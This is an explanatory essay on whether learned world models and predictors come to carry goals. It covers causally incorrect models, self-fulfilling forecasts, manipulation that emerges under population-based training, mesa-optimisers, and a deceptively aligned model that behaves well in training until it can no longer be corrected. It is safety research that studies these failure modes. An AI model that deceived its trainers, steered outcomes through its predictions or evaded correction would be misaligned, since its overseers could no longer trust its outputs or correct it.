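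A model could be trained to predict recorded players at a fork in a maze, where the treasure lies to the left in half the mazes and to the right in the others. The players take the fork leading to the treasure 90% of the time, on whichever side it lies. A model that ignores the treasure can do no better than assign each direction a 50% probability, which gives a log loss of one bit per fork. A model that locates the treasure and assigns that side a 90% probability has an average loss of about 0.47 bits. Training therefore pushes the model to represent the treasure and which way leads to it, although the data contain no reward signal. If the treasure is several junctions away in a maze that the model has never seen, the model may have to do much of the players' route-finding to predict them well.

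Players can also differ from one another. Suppose half of them seek the treasure 90% of the time and half avoid it 90% of the time. At a player's first fork the predictor can only say 50:50. If the player goes towards the treasure, the probability that this is a seeker rises to 0.9, and the right prediction for the next fork is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

in favour of the treasure. A good predictor of mixed recordings thus has a reason to infer what each player is after. As with the mouse and its cheese, the goal still belongs to the player, and nothing in the loss favours predictions that help anyone reach the treasure.

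A world model given the recorded player's actions does not need to predict that player, but it still has to predict anyone else in the scene, such as people on a street or other players in a multiplayer game. Their choices also affect what happens next, and the action labels do not include them.

### When supplying the actions is not enough

Action labels can mislead a model if the person or program that acted had information the model lacks. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that enters a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It can hug the bear or run away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away.

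Train a model to predict the reward from the two actions "visit forest" and "hug", without telling it which bear appeared. The correct answer for an agent that hugs regardless is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But the agent in the recordings could see the bear. If it hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies, then 90% of the recorded hugs involved a teddy, and the model learns

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85

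The behaviour policy has come back in through the probability of each bear:

p(bear | forest, hug) ∝ p(bear | forest) × π(hug | bear)

The model has learned that hugging is correlated with teddies, and a planner will treat this as if hugging produced them. Suppose the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Going to the forest is worth at most 0.5, even if the agent always reacts correctly to the bear, but a planner that uses the model leaves home because it calculates that the forest is worth 0.85.

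Rezende and colleagues call such a model causally incorrect because its probabilities are right for the recorded behaviour but wrong for an agent that chooses its actions differently. More data from the same policy won't fix the error, and a better policy makes it worse. When they generated 500 random behaviour policies for the forest, the uncorrected model became more unrealistically optimistic as the policies improved. A predictor trained on a skilled agent's behaviour can therefore overestimate how well other behaviour would turn out.

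The correction gives the model a variable that carries everything the agent's knowledge contributed to its action. One choice is the action the agent intended before the program added random exploration. The model can then separate intended hugs from those that happened by chance, and learn what each leads to. In a 3D maze with food on a randomly chosen side, the corrected model imagined food about half the time, as it should. The drawback for anyone who wants a goal-free predictor is that the model must now predict what the agent will intend, which makes the behaviour policy an explicit part of the model. A planner can at least replace the rule that turns intentions into actions.

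Rezende and colleagues count MuZero among the models at risk, because it predicts ahead from a list of actions without receiving or generating the observations in between. They add that several of its properties reduce the effect. The problem disappears in a deterministic game, because the starting position and the actions fix everything that follows. It also disappears for a model that uses the full observation at every step, provided the actor saw nothing more. Recordings of people may well fail to meet that condition. A player who remembers a village behind a hill will turn towards it, and a model that no longer retains information about the village may learn that turning that way tends to make villages appear.

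An agent can also keep its model's mistakes from being corrected by never testing them. Economists study this as Berk-Nash equilibrium, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes: the policy is the best one according to the model, and the model is the best fit to the data that this policy produces. The measure of fit weights the model's error for each action by the probability that the policy takes that action. If the robot's model wrongly shows a wall across the left-hand corridor, the robot never goes left, so the error gets a weight of zero and training never corrects it. From outside, this error looks the same as a false wall that a steering model might predict to keep the robot where it is, but it doesn't require the model to have a goal.

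### Training the model towards high return

In all of these cases the loss still favours accurate predictions of something, whether images, rewards or values. MuZero's loss penalises the model for overestimating a value just as it does for underestimating it. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, drop this feature. Since a more accurate model isn't always more useful, they propose to train the model and the policy on one shared objective:

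L = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r̃ₜ ]

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log( p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a) ) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

The expectation is over the policy's experience inside the model. In the modified reward r̃, p stands for the real dynamics and q for the model. The first term favours high reward, the second penalises transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality, and the third is a constant. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for any model and policy, L is never larger than the logarithm of the policy's expected return in the real environment, as long as rewards are positive. Raising L by changing either the model or the policy therefore raises the lower bound on the policy's expected return in the real environment.

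Nobody knows p, so a classifier learns to tell real transitions from imagined ones, and its output C, the probability that a transition is real, supplies the ratio. The model's weights then change to increase

V(s′) + log( C / (1 − C) )

averaged over the next states s′ that it generates. The model scores well by generating states that look real and that the critic rates highly. If it minimised MuZero's loss it would learn how good a state is, whereas here it learns to predict good states.

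With this bias, the best model gives each whole sequence τ of states and actions a probability proportional to p(τ) × R(τ), its real probability times its return. If an action is equally likely to lead to a return of 3 or 1, the products are 1.5 and 0.5, so the model predicts the better outcome 75% of the time. Eysenbach and colleagues present this optimism as a benefit because it can help an agent explore. The modified reward corrects for it during training by penalising the policy for transitions that are unrealistically good. But with the ordinary reward, the same model overestimates the return, so anyone who detached it and used it as a neutral simulator would get systematically optimistic predictions.

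Of the objectives here, this one comes closest to training a model to steer, because it selects for predictions that help the agent succeed. The trained network may still have learned only to predict optimistically, without computing anything about who will act on its predictions. The evidence that the objective helps is modest. It comes from simulations of simple tasks and from a larger-scale method, only loosely based on the theory, that matched earlier model-based agents and did better on some hard exploration problems. None of the systems in the table above trains its dynamics model this way.

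Training a world model and a policy on a joint objective is also different from putting them in one network. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that world action models, which predict both future observations and the actions to take, blur the boundary between prediction and action. If such a network only imitates recorded actions, the behaviour policy shapes it, but its training doesn't reward it for predicting high-return futures. Adding a term for high return to the loss on its predicted observations would create that incentive.

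### Agents contain world models, but the converse does not follow

Dropping the world model from an agent's design doesn't necessarily keep one out of the agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its architecture. They consider agents that receive a goal and choose actions to reach it. A goal may consist of up to n subgoals in order, and for every such goal the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, they show how to recover each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

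√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n = 101 and 0.007 when n = 10,001. Goal length matters more than reliability here, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of subgoals.

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets to estimate probabilities in its environment, without looking inside its network. Suppose a sticky door opens with some unknown probability, and a robot can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can step left first and succeed if the door opens at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or step right first and succeed if the door opens more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the likelier option, so its first step shows whether it acts as if the door will open more than 30 times. The test is then repeated with higher thresholds.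 If the robot switches from right to left at about 60, the door opens about 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state and to agents that act partly at random. The agents that act partly at random must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate.

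This theorem depends on the agent having a range of goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with a single fixed reward. The robot with the merged rooms acts perfectly while both rooms give reward, yet its model is wrong. Value equivalence leads to the same conclusion, since adding more functions to the test set eventually rules out every model except the true one. A developer should expect an agent trained on very many different goals to leave out less of the environment than one trained on a single score.

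The theorem doesn't imply the converse, that a good enough world model must contain an agent. A table that lists the probability of each next square for every square and action in the maze is a perfect world model, but it takes no goal as input and doesn't compare or recommend actions. Richens and colleagues describe three quantities, the environment's dynamics, the goal and the policy, and note that methods exist for working out each one from the other two. Planning, for example, produces a policy from the dynamics and a goal. The dynamics alone determine neither the goal nor the policy, since the same table can be used to plan for a robot whose goal is to reach the exit and for one whose goal is to avoid it.

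Even in the direction that holds, the theorem shows only that the policy encodes the dynamics. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses them to plan. The maze table also does not prove that trained predictors are free of agents, because a neural network may contain more than its task requires.

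## Arguments about whether a predictor becomes an agent

A table of probabilities can be a perfect world model with no agent in it, so whether a trained network also contains an agent depends on what its training favours. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on model-based reinforcement learning, argues that training by prediction alone doesn't favour agents. His argument starts with agents whose world model and value function are separate data structures. Engineers may be unable to interpret the numbers in either structure, but they know where each is stored in memory, what it is for and which errors update it, so they can reason about each from its own training.

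Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, applies this to a world model that learns only from prediction error. He is slightly optimistic that developers who follow good practice can keep this part from manipulating anything. He would be much more optimistic about a probabilistic graph, whose variables engineers can inspect, than about a deep neural network. (He also expects the agent as a whole to be dangerously misaligned by default, however harmless its world model is.)

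### The gradient argument

Suppose a world model with weights θ outputs a prediction q, and the camera recorded the observation y. The gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂q) × (∂q/∂θ)

Here y is a constant. Now let a robot act on the prediction, so that q affects the next observation, y′, and through it the next loss, L′. To get credit for this effect, the model would need a further term in its gradient:

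(∂L′/∂y′) × (∂y′/∂q) × (∂q/∂θ)

The middle factor describes how the world responds to the prediction. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, omits this factor because the learner receives y′ as a recorded number, not as a function of q.

The false wall in the maze shows what follows from this:

1. The model wrongly predicts a wall across the left-hand corridor, and the robot turns back.
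2. If the recording includes a view down that corridor, the loss compares the prediction with it, and the update makes the false wall less likely. If there is no such view, the prediction gets no update.
3. The robot now travels through plain corridors, so the model's later losses are small. Their gradients improve its predictions of those corridors, but give no credit to the false wall that sent the robot there.
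4. A tendency to predict convenient walls may still arise by accident. Training gives it no advantage, so later updates are as likely to weaken it as to strengthen it.

Byrnes uses the word "postdiction" for learning from answers that already exist. The language model GPT-3 learned by guessing words that people had probably written years before, so no guess could change the answer. Dreamer's world model also learns from stored frames. The argument applies less clearly to critics, because the agent acts partly on a critic's estimate before receiving the reward that corrects it. Byrnes sees a potential incentive problem if the critic's computation could influence events in some unusual way.

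Byrnes adds that the learner should use backpropagation, not trial and error. A network might in principle corrupt its own recorded loss by row-hammering, which means reading one row of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. One commenter objected that if this lowers the loss, the gradient will push the network towards it. Byrnes replied that backpropagation differentiates the loss as the programmers wrote it, and that formula doesn't include memory faults. Trial and error uses the loss the computer actually reports, so it would reinforce and refine the trick.

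### Predictions that change the outcome

Treutlein and Hudson extend the argument to predictions that do influence their own targets. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023) considers a forecaster who announces a probability p, after which the event has a probability f(p). With squared error as the loss, the expected loss is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures the uncertainty of the event itself, which a forecaster that influences the event could reduce by making it more predictable.

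Suppose a bank's depositors react to a published forecast of its failure, so that a forecast of p makes the probability of failure f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p. If the forecaster announces that failure is certain, failure becomes 90% likely and the expected loss is 0.10. The accurate forecast is two thirds, because announcing it makes failure that likely, but its expected loss is 0.22. A forecaster that minimised expected loss, including the forecast's effect on the outcome, would therefore announce certain failure. Gradient descent on observed outcomes ends up at two thirds instead. At p = 1 the bank still survives one time in ten, and those outcomes pull the forecast down. The average update is proportional to p − f(p), so the forecast settles only where it equals the probability of failure it produces.

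Treutlein and Hudson prove this for a wide class of scoring rules, provided the event doesn't react too strongly to the forecast. They call such a forecast a fixed point. If there are several, the starting weights and the details of training, not optimisation by the model, determine which one it reaches. This is an improvement over steering, but the forecasts can still do harm. With a forecast of zero, the bank would have failed only 20% of the time. Treutlein and Hudson consider predictors safest when they predict only things they can't influence.

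Retraining can produce the same drift even when forecasts have no influence within a single training run. Suppose the bank's forecaster starts at zero and, after each round, is retrained to match the latest failure rate. Its forecasts go from 0 to 0.2, 0.34 and 0.44, and approach two thirds.

Byrnes describes a more lopsided case, in which people secretly watch a model's predictions about share prices. They buy when it keeps predicting a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it predicts a fall, because they don't like betting against shares. The model is often wrong when it predicts a fall and seldom wrong when it predicts a rise, so it gradually stops predicting falls. Its predictions become self-fulfilling, although no update rewarded it for moving the market. A test for steering might well find nothing here, since the trained model would give the same forecast whether or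 not anyone would act on it.

Byrnes suggests either keeping the consequences of the model's predictions out of its data or telling the model what people did with those predictions. With that information, the model could learn that the price rose because people read its forecast and bought. World models in reinforcement learning partly follow the second suggestion, because they usually receive the agent's actions as input. But the actions don't explain everything if the policy knew something the model doesn't, as in the example of the bears in the forest.

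Another of Byrnes's examples is a reasoning error. A model might judge a prediction by simulating the future that would follow and estimating how plausible that future is. If the prediction would have strange consequences, the model may rate it as less likely, when the correct inference is that strange consequences are likely. The model would then be choosing its output partly based on what would follow from it. Byrnes expects training to correct this error, along with other bad heuristics, as the model improves.

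### Selection brings the incentive back

A model can gain from steering even if its gradient contains no term for steering. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it. The gradient argument shows that the incentive to steer is hidden, not that it is absent, and another part of the training procedure may reveal it.

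They tested this on a very simple prediction problem. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its variance at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now in exchange for an easier task later. Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never did it.

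Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. The loss stayed the same and each learner still followed its short-sighted gradient, but large populations often ended up making the manipulative prediction. Learners that happened to make it had easier targets and scored better, so the procedure copied their weights.

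A second test had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point at the next step. The agents were supposed to care only about the current step, so they should always have defected. Simple policy-gradient agents did, but agents under population-based training, which selects among agents, often cooperated. Some agents trained without this selection also cooperated. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, three of five runs settled at about 80–90% cooperation. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees cooperation after cooperation, which scores 0, and defection after defection, which scores −0.5. It therefore credits its present cooperation with the benefit of having cooperated on the previous move. An agent meant to care only about immediate reward can thus still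 fail to act that way if its data don't separate the effects of its present and previous moves.

Rotating the learners through different copies of the environment removed most of the effect in both tests, because the benefits of each learner's manipulation went to the next learner. Rotation didn't work well in a more complex simulation of news recommendation. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the range of people who kept using the service. These extra changes appeared only in learners with more than 60% accuracy. The toy environments were built to make manipulation possible and easy to find, but they do establish that an outer loop can produce manipulation that the gradient argument would rule out.

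The obvious outer loop around a world model's training is a research team that keeps the model whose agent scores best. A false prediction that makes the policy more successful will then count in the model's favour. A single choice selects only weakly for such predictions, but population-based training repeats the selection many times in one run and continues training from the selected weights. Treutlein and Hudson likewise warn that a search over training settings would favour steering if it scored each candidate by its accumulated loss. The remedy is to choose among world models by their accuracy on recorded data that none of them influenced.

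### Could a planner arise inside the predictor?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues raise the possibility that training may produce a network that itself runs a search, even if it does not reward searching directly, because searching is a good way to do the task. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it, and they call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser. Programmers choose the training loss but not the objective of the inner search, so the two can differ.

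They illustrate the pressure towards search with a small model. Training has P bits of "optimisation power" to spend, where each bit halves the set of possible policies. It can spend them on ready-made rules for N different situations, or it can spend c(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation. The best choice of x maximises

(P − c(x))/N + x

Suppose training can supply P = 10,000 bits of optimisation in total, and building a search that contributes 20 bits to each situation uses 2,000 of them. With ten situations, rules alone provide 1,000 bits per situation, while rules combined with search provide only 820. With 1,000 situations, rules alone provide 10 bits per situation and the mixed solution provides 28. The mixed solution provides more whenever there are more than 100 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable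 assumptions, but it shows why varied tasks could favour an inner search.

A bias toward simplicity may also favour mesa-optimisers. A list of every turn through one long maze takes more space than a short program that can solve any maze, so a learner with a strong bias toward compact solutions might find the program even if it has only seen one maze. Learning to predict people may have the same effect, because people plan, and a network that can reason about planning may be able to reuse that machinery to plan. However, gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it has to reach a mesa-optimiser through intermediate versions that each improve the loss, but half a search algorithm may be useless.

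Byrnes accepts much of this. He thinks that inner searches are close to inevitable in a good predictor and that most of them are harmless. A network may try several explanations of a scene and keep the one that fits best, which is technically optimisation. If its criterion for "best" is slightly wrong, it predicts badly, and further training corrects the error. He proposes to rule out only what he calls "4th-wall-breaking" processing, meaning computation that happens because of its anticipated effects outside the algorithm. This is very close to steering. A predictor's task requires it to compute a lot about the world, but not to treat its own calculations as actions in that world.

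Byrnes admits that the barrier isn't perfect. Some people take seriously the idea that our universe is a simulation, and a few may try to influence whoever is running it. Nobody trained them to go from reasoning inside their world to acting on a world outside it. His hunch is that the step is larger for a predictor, because people already choose actions by their consequences.

### The dispute about simplicity

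Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that Byrnes had left out deception. On AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Hubinger explains the problem using the example of mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. A network that learns to seek the exit and one that learns to seek the arrow behave identically in training, and differ only when someone moves the arrow. A more capable arrow-seeker might work out that it was in training and head for the exit until nobody could correct it.

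The equivalent in a world model would be a network with its own goal that predicts accurately during training and distorts its predictions later. It would have the same training loss as an honest predictor, so the gradient argument doesn't rule it out. Hubinger expects deception mainly because training tends to find simple solutions, and a general planner with an arbitrary goal may be simpler than the alternatives. He didn't claim that training would reward deception in particular.

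Byrnes replied that this is plausible for a robot, which needs to plan to earn any reward. Once it has a planner, almost any goal will produce good behaviour in training, provided the robot knows it is in training. A predictor, he argued, doesn't need to plan actions in the real world, so a network without that ability should be simpler and predict just as well. He then gave the best counterargument, that real-world planning may require little beyond the abilities a good predictor needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies. Hubinger confirmed that this was basically his objection, and Byrnes said he would probably disagree but wasn't very certain.

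Whether a predictor becomes an agent is the main crux, and it is partly an empirical question. Researchers have decoded plans from trained networks, though mostly from networks whose task was to act. The architecture matters too. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network is less likely to benefit from developing its own search if programmers supply a strong one, and that training will select a reward model for accurate predictions even when an inaccurate prediction would produce a better policy. Both points support the view that Dreamer's world model stays free of goals, since the agent has a separate policy to choose actions.

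These arguments favour MuZero much less. Its network is trained to predict what its tree search will recommend, so its loss falls as it gets better at doing part of the search internally. Training therefore still encourages planning within the model, even though a search is supplied.

Byrnes has since repeated that a full planning agent hidden in the world model is quite unlikely in model-based systems. A commenter agreed that this failure was not likely in practice, but argued that the actor and the critic would probably learn specialised world models of their own, and that value and planning could easily leak into the main one unless somebody actively prevented it. The commenter found labels such as "world model" and "critic" confusing and advised looking at architecture and training methods instead. Byrnes answered that his analysis would be the same if he called the reward function "function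 #5829".

The published systems support the commenter's point about leakage. In DreamerV3, the component called a world model very likely learns from the critic's errors. Byrnes's argument still holds, because he assumed a model trained purely on prediction, but it applies to fewer systems than the name "world model" suggests.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to turn this kind of reasoning into a safety guarantee. The Predictor in their Scientist AI design assigns probabilities to statements in natural language. It learns from a fixed dataset, and its training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no reward, ranking or selection may depend on what happens after someone uses a prediction. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of the Predictor based on the errors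 those versions make after release. They can add later observations to the data for a new training run, but not to the current one.

Dreamer 4's video pretraining comes close to this condition, because people had finished playing the recorded games before training began. It would fall short if the researchers chose the pretraining settings by how well the finished agents played. Earlier Dreamer agents don't meet the condition, because a policy trained on the model's predictions keeps gathering the model's training data.

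Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their loss and prove, under their assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training raises that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

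They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many false reassurances that fit together. Suppose a safety check uses the Predictor to assess each step of a harmful plan. A single random error might let one step through, but the plan needs a series of errors in the same direction. They give the same reply to the worry about inner optimisers, arguing that the harm requires this pattern of errors whatever produces them, and that such patterns are rare.

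C is harder to estimate. A hidden planner is a compact mechanism that could produce all the coordinated errors at once. If training favours compact searches, as Hubinger and colleagues suspect, it could greatly raise the share of dangerous predictors even if no signal rewards danger. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is probably small because nothing in the training points towards dangerous predictors, but they don't prove it. They also concede that an inner optimiser might hold beliefs that never appear in the Predictor's stated explanations. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Predictor as one component of a larger system, which still needs independent verification and operational controls.

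### Ruthenis's inert world model

Thane Ruthenis wants to avoid building an agent at all. *Research Agenda* proposes a process that compresses a large body of data into a world model written in a human-readable language such as Python. The shortest description of the world wouldn't state the same fact twice, so Ruthenis expects it to be organised in layers, with cells described once and organs described in terms of cells. People could then study the model like a large codebase and look for things like medical ways to raise human intelligence or a solution to alignment.

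Ruthenis is cautiously optimistic that a separately trained world model can stay inert, but warns that anything so strongly optimised is dangerous by nature. The process that builds the model must not develop goals either. Much of that process doesn't exist yet, and Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas about how to divide raw data into samples the process could learn from.

One commenter doubted that a model could be both powerful and readable, citing a theorem by Shane Legg that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis answered that Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people use it easily because they can look up one part at a time. The reply is fair about size, but it assumes that knowledge of the world divides into parts as neatly as an encyclopedia does.

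Byrnes argues that building a really good world model requires agency, because there is no end of things to find out. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts could discover more about them than any human has ever known, including whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool wrinkles. The possibilities multiply even faster for inventions that don't exist yet. Byrnes thinks a system can only choose which facts are worth the effort of finding out if it wants something.

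Ruthenis replies that people can supply the direction by choosing a dataset about the phenomenon they want to understand. The model also doesn't need to store every possible idea in advance. A person who has never thought of a triangular light bulb can imagine one by combining two concepts, and an operator who understood the model well enough could combine its concepts in the same way.

Ruthenis's argument seems stronger for learning from existing data. Dreamer 4's transformer learned a great deal about Minecraft from recordings of human play before anyone gave it a reward. What the players wanted determined what the model saw, but this did not give the model a goal. Byrnes's objection is stronger when knowledge depends on a long series of experiments, each chosen based on the results of the last. Human operators could make those choices, but slowly, and developers would be tempted to have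 an agent make them instead. Most reinforcement-learning systems already do this by having the policy collect the model's data.

### Agents inside the model

Another commenter argued to Ruthenis that the idea of a "non-agentic" world model is mistaken from the start, because people and other agents shape so much of the world that a good model has to model them. Some of these agents might suspect that they are in a simulation and try to influence whoever is running it. If the model is accurate, its simulated versions of them will also try to do this.

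Ruthenis considers this one of the main failures to guard against and suggests several ways to avoid it. The simplest is to leave agents out of the data. A model of physics or biology might be enough for medical research, and a model of mathematics for proving theorems, though reasoning about the mathematics of agents could reintroduce them. With a better theory of what agents are, developers might also be able to prevent the process from building agents into the model.

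Other answers depend on the quality of the model. If a simulated agent breaks out of the simulation, the model has represented part of the world incorrectly, and a process good enough to correct its other errors should correct this one. A good model also wouldn't simulate everyone step by step. It would predict the likely result directly, just as a mathematician can replace an infinite series with the sine function. Another answer is that if the surrounding program is secure, an agent inside it can only do something limited, such as supply proofs for a separate program to check.

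The commenter was not persuaded. Agents are part of physics and biology, and even when data contain no people, people chose what to record. A model that left out all the effects of agents could become very unreliable. Attempts to influence the outside world are also not always modelling errors, since some real people behave as if they were in a simulation, and an accurate model should predict this.

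Byrnes takes the possibility seriously in his own proposal and is mildly optimistic. He would protect the system in its early stages and later rely on the complete agent to avoid simulating hostile minds in detail. One of his readers pointed out that this leaves a gap early in training, when the system may already be able to simulate an agent but not yet able to recognise the danger.

A simulated agent can cause harm even if the model never loses control of it. If an operator asks an accurate predictor what a skilled manipulator would write to them, the correct answer is a manipulative message. The goal belongs to the imagined writer, like the mouse's goal of finding cheese, but the operator still reads the message. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by labelling ordinary text in the training data as something that a particular source asserted, and asking the Predictor whether a claim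 is true instead of what somebody would say about it. They specify what this labelling has to achieve but don't give a finished algorithm, and it is less clear how the method would apply to a model that predicts video. Leaving people out of the data would be safer, but then the model would probably not learn the concept of human values that Wentworth hoped to find in it.

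## Experiments that remove value signals or test the model on unfamiliar behaviour

If agents performed much worse with a world model trained on prediction alone, developers would let reward and value gradients into the model, whatever the arguments about safety. Researchers can measure the effect on performance with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and compares the results. The ablations published so far were meant to explain performance, so they provide only indirect evidence about goals.

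### DreamerV2 without reward gradients

Hafner and colleagues ran two such ablations on 55 Atari games, using a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2. They put a stop-gradient between the latent state and the reward predictor in the first, and between the latent state and the image decoder in the second.

Blocking the reward gradients raised the score on 15 games, lowered it on 22 and left it within 5% on the other 18. If each of these 37 changes were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. Blocking the image gradients lowered the score on 51 games and raised it on 3, with one tie.

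| Version of DreamerV2 | Clipped record mean | Gamer median | Gamer mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.25 | 1.64 | 11.33 |
| No reward gradients | 0.24 | 1.68 | 6.18 |
| No image gradients | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.25 | 1.66 | 5.95 |

The gamer scores set random play at 0 and a professional gamer's score at 1. The clipped record mean sets the human world record at 1 instead, and counts any score above it as 1.

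Without reward gradients the gamer mean fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but this need not contradict the rest of the table, because the fall probably comes from a handful of games. The gamer was bad at a few games, and an agent's score on those can dominate the average. In the reference scores that Hafner and colleagues later used for DreamerV3, random play earns 16,257 points at Video Pinball and the gamer only 17,668. DreamerV3 scored 940,631, so its margin over random play is 655 times the gamer's, and this one game supplies about a third of its gamer mean over 57 games. Measured against the world record, the same score is worth about 1%. The last row of the table also supports this explanation. Removing layer normalisation, a routine step that keeps a network's activations in a steady range, cut DreamerV2's gamer mean even further but left the clipped record mean unchanged.

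This experiment bears on value content, one of the three meanings of "goal-directed". The stop-gradient makes the reward predictor work like a probe, because it has to read reward from a latent state that its own loss can't shape. The critic does the same for value. An agent that learns in imagination would play badly if these predictions were poor, so the nearly unchanged scores suggest that learning to predict images already puts most of the necessary information about reward into the latent state. Finding value content in a Dreamer model therefore wouldn't be enough to show that it came from training on reward.

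Reward still influenced the ablated model because a reward-seeking policy gathered its data. The loss for predicting episode endings may also have shaped the model, since the published description mentions no stop-gradient on it. In many games, whether an episode ends is close to a survival signal. The ablation can't detect planning or steering.

Without the reward gradients, performance improved on 15 games and declined on 22. Hafner and colleagues suggest, based on the improvements, that a representation not tied to past rewards may generalise better to new situations, but other experiments would have to test this hypothesis.

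### DreamerV3 and the one-pixel ball

The same question about value arises for DreamerV3, because its critic very likely helps to train its world model. Hafner and colleagues repeated the ablation on 14 varied tasks, this time blocking reward and value gradients together. They found that performance depends mainly on image reconstruction, and that the reward and value gradients improve it further on some of the tasks. They published learning curves for this comparison but no summary scores, and because they blocked both signals at once, the contribution of value can't be separated from that of reward. As with DreamerV2, the test shows only how useful value content is.

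Hafner and colleagues suspected that DreamerV2's world model failed to capture the ball in Video Pinball, which is only one pixel in size. A value gradient would strongly push the model to track the ball, which may explain why some tasks benefit from one.

The later DreamerV3 complicates this explanation because it also reconstructs images, yet it beat MuZero's score of 775,304 at Video Pinball. The critic's gradient may have helped it represent the ball, but DreamerV3 also changed the network, the optimiser and the treatment of rewards. An ablation of that gradient on this one game would test the possibility and take little compute.

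### MuDreamer learns from value instead of images

In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) removed the image-reconstruction signal instead. They modified DreamerV3 so that the decoder's gradient no longer trained the rest of the world model, which learned to predict rewards, episode endings, values and past actions. The value target combines recorded rewards with estimates from a slowly updated copy of the value predictor. The network predicts each past action from the latent state before it and an encoding of the image after it.

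This action loss mostly teaches the model what each action does, but it also gives the behaviour policy a way in. By Bayes' rule, the correct answer is

p(a | s, s′) ∝ π(a | s) × p(s′ | s, a)

where s and s′ are the situations before and after the action a. If two actions lead to nearly the same image, the best guess is the one that the policy takes more often.

On 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, MuDreamer averaged 784.7 points out of a possible 1,000. Its average fell to 628.8 without the value predictor, 648.0 without the action predictor, and 505.4 without either. So value gradients matter a great deal to a model that can't learn from images, whereas DreamerV2 lost little without reward gradients. A developer who wants to keep value out of the world model needs another rich signal to replace it.

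Burchi and Timofte reported that MuDreamer beat DreamerV3, which scored 739.6 on the same tasks. Hafner and colleagues report 861 for DreamerV3 in their revised preprint, so MuDreamer no longer leads. The revision also weakens the evidence on small objects. On Reacher Hard, where an arm has to touch a tiny target, MuDreamer scored 733 to DreamerV3's 499, but DreamerV3's revised score is 862.

The two kinds of model differed more clearly in a second test, where Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds with videos filmed from moving cars, using different videos for training and testing. MuDreamer still averaged 517.0 points, while their own implementation of DreamerV3 averaged 83.6, not far above the 47.9 from random actions. In the task of swinging a ball into a cup, MuDreamer scored 904.5 and DreamerV3 scored 27.9.

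Reconstructed images also showed what each model had kept. MuDreamer's came from a decoder trained on its latent state behind a stop-gradient, so training the decoder did not change the state. With plain backgrounds, the decoder reconstructed the whole scene easily, even though no loss required MuDreamer to preserve it. With the driving videos, it reconstructed the robot's body in front of a blurred or single-coloured background, while DreamerV3 reproduced the background and lost the body.

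These pictures fit the theory of value equivalence, under which a model may drop whatever doesn't affect value but doesn't have to. MuDreamer kept the irrelevant details when they were simple and discarded them when they were hard to represent. Discarding them helps with control, but it is worrying for oversight because the model could also discard a person walking through the background, who would be as irrelevant to the robot's reward as the passing cars.

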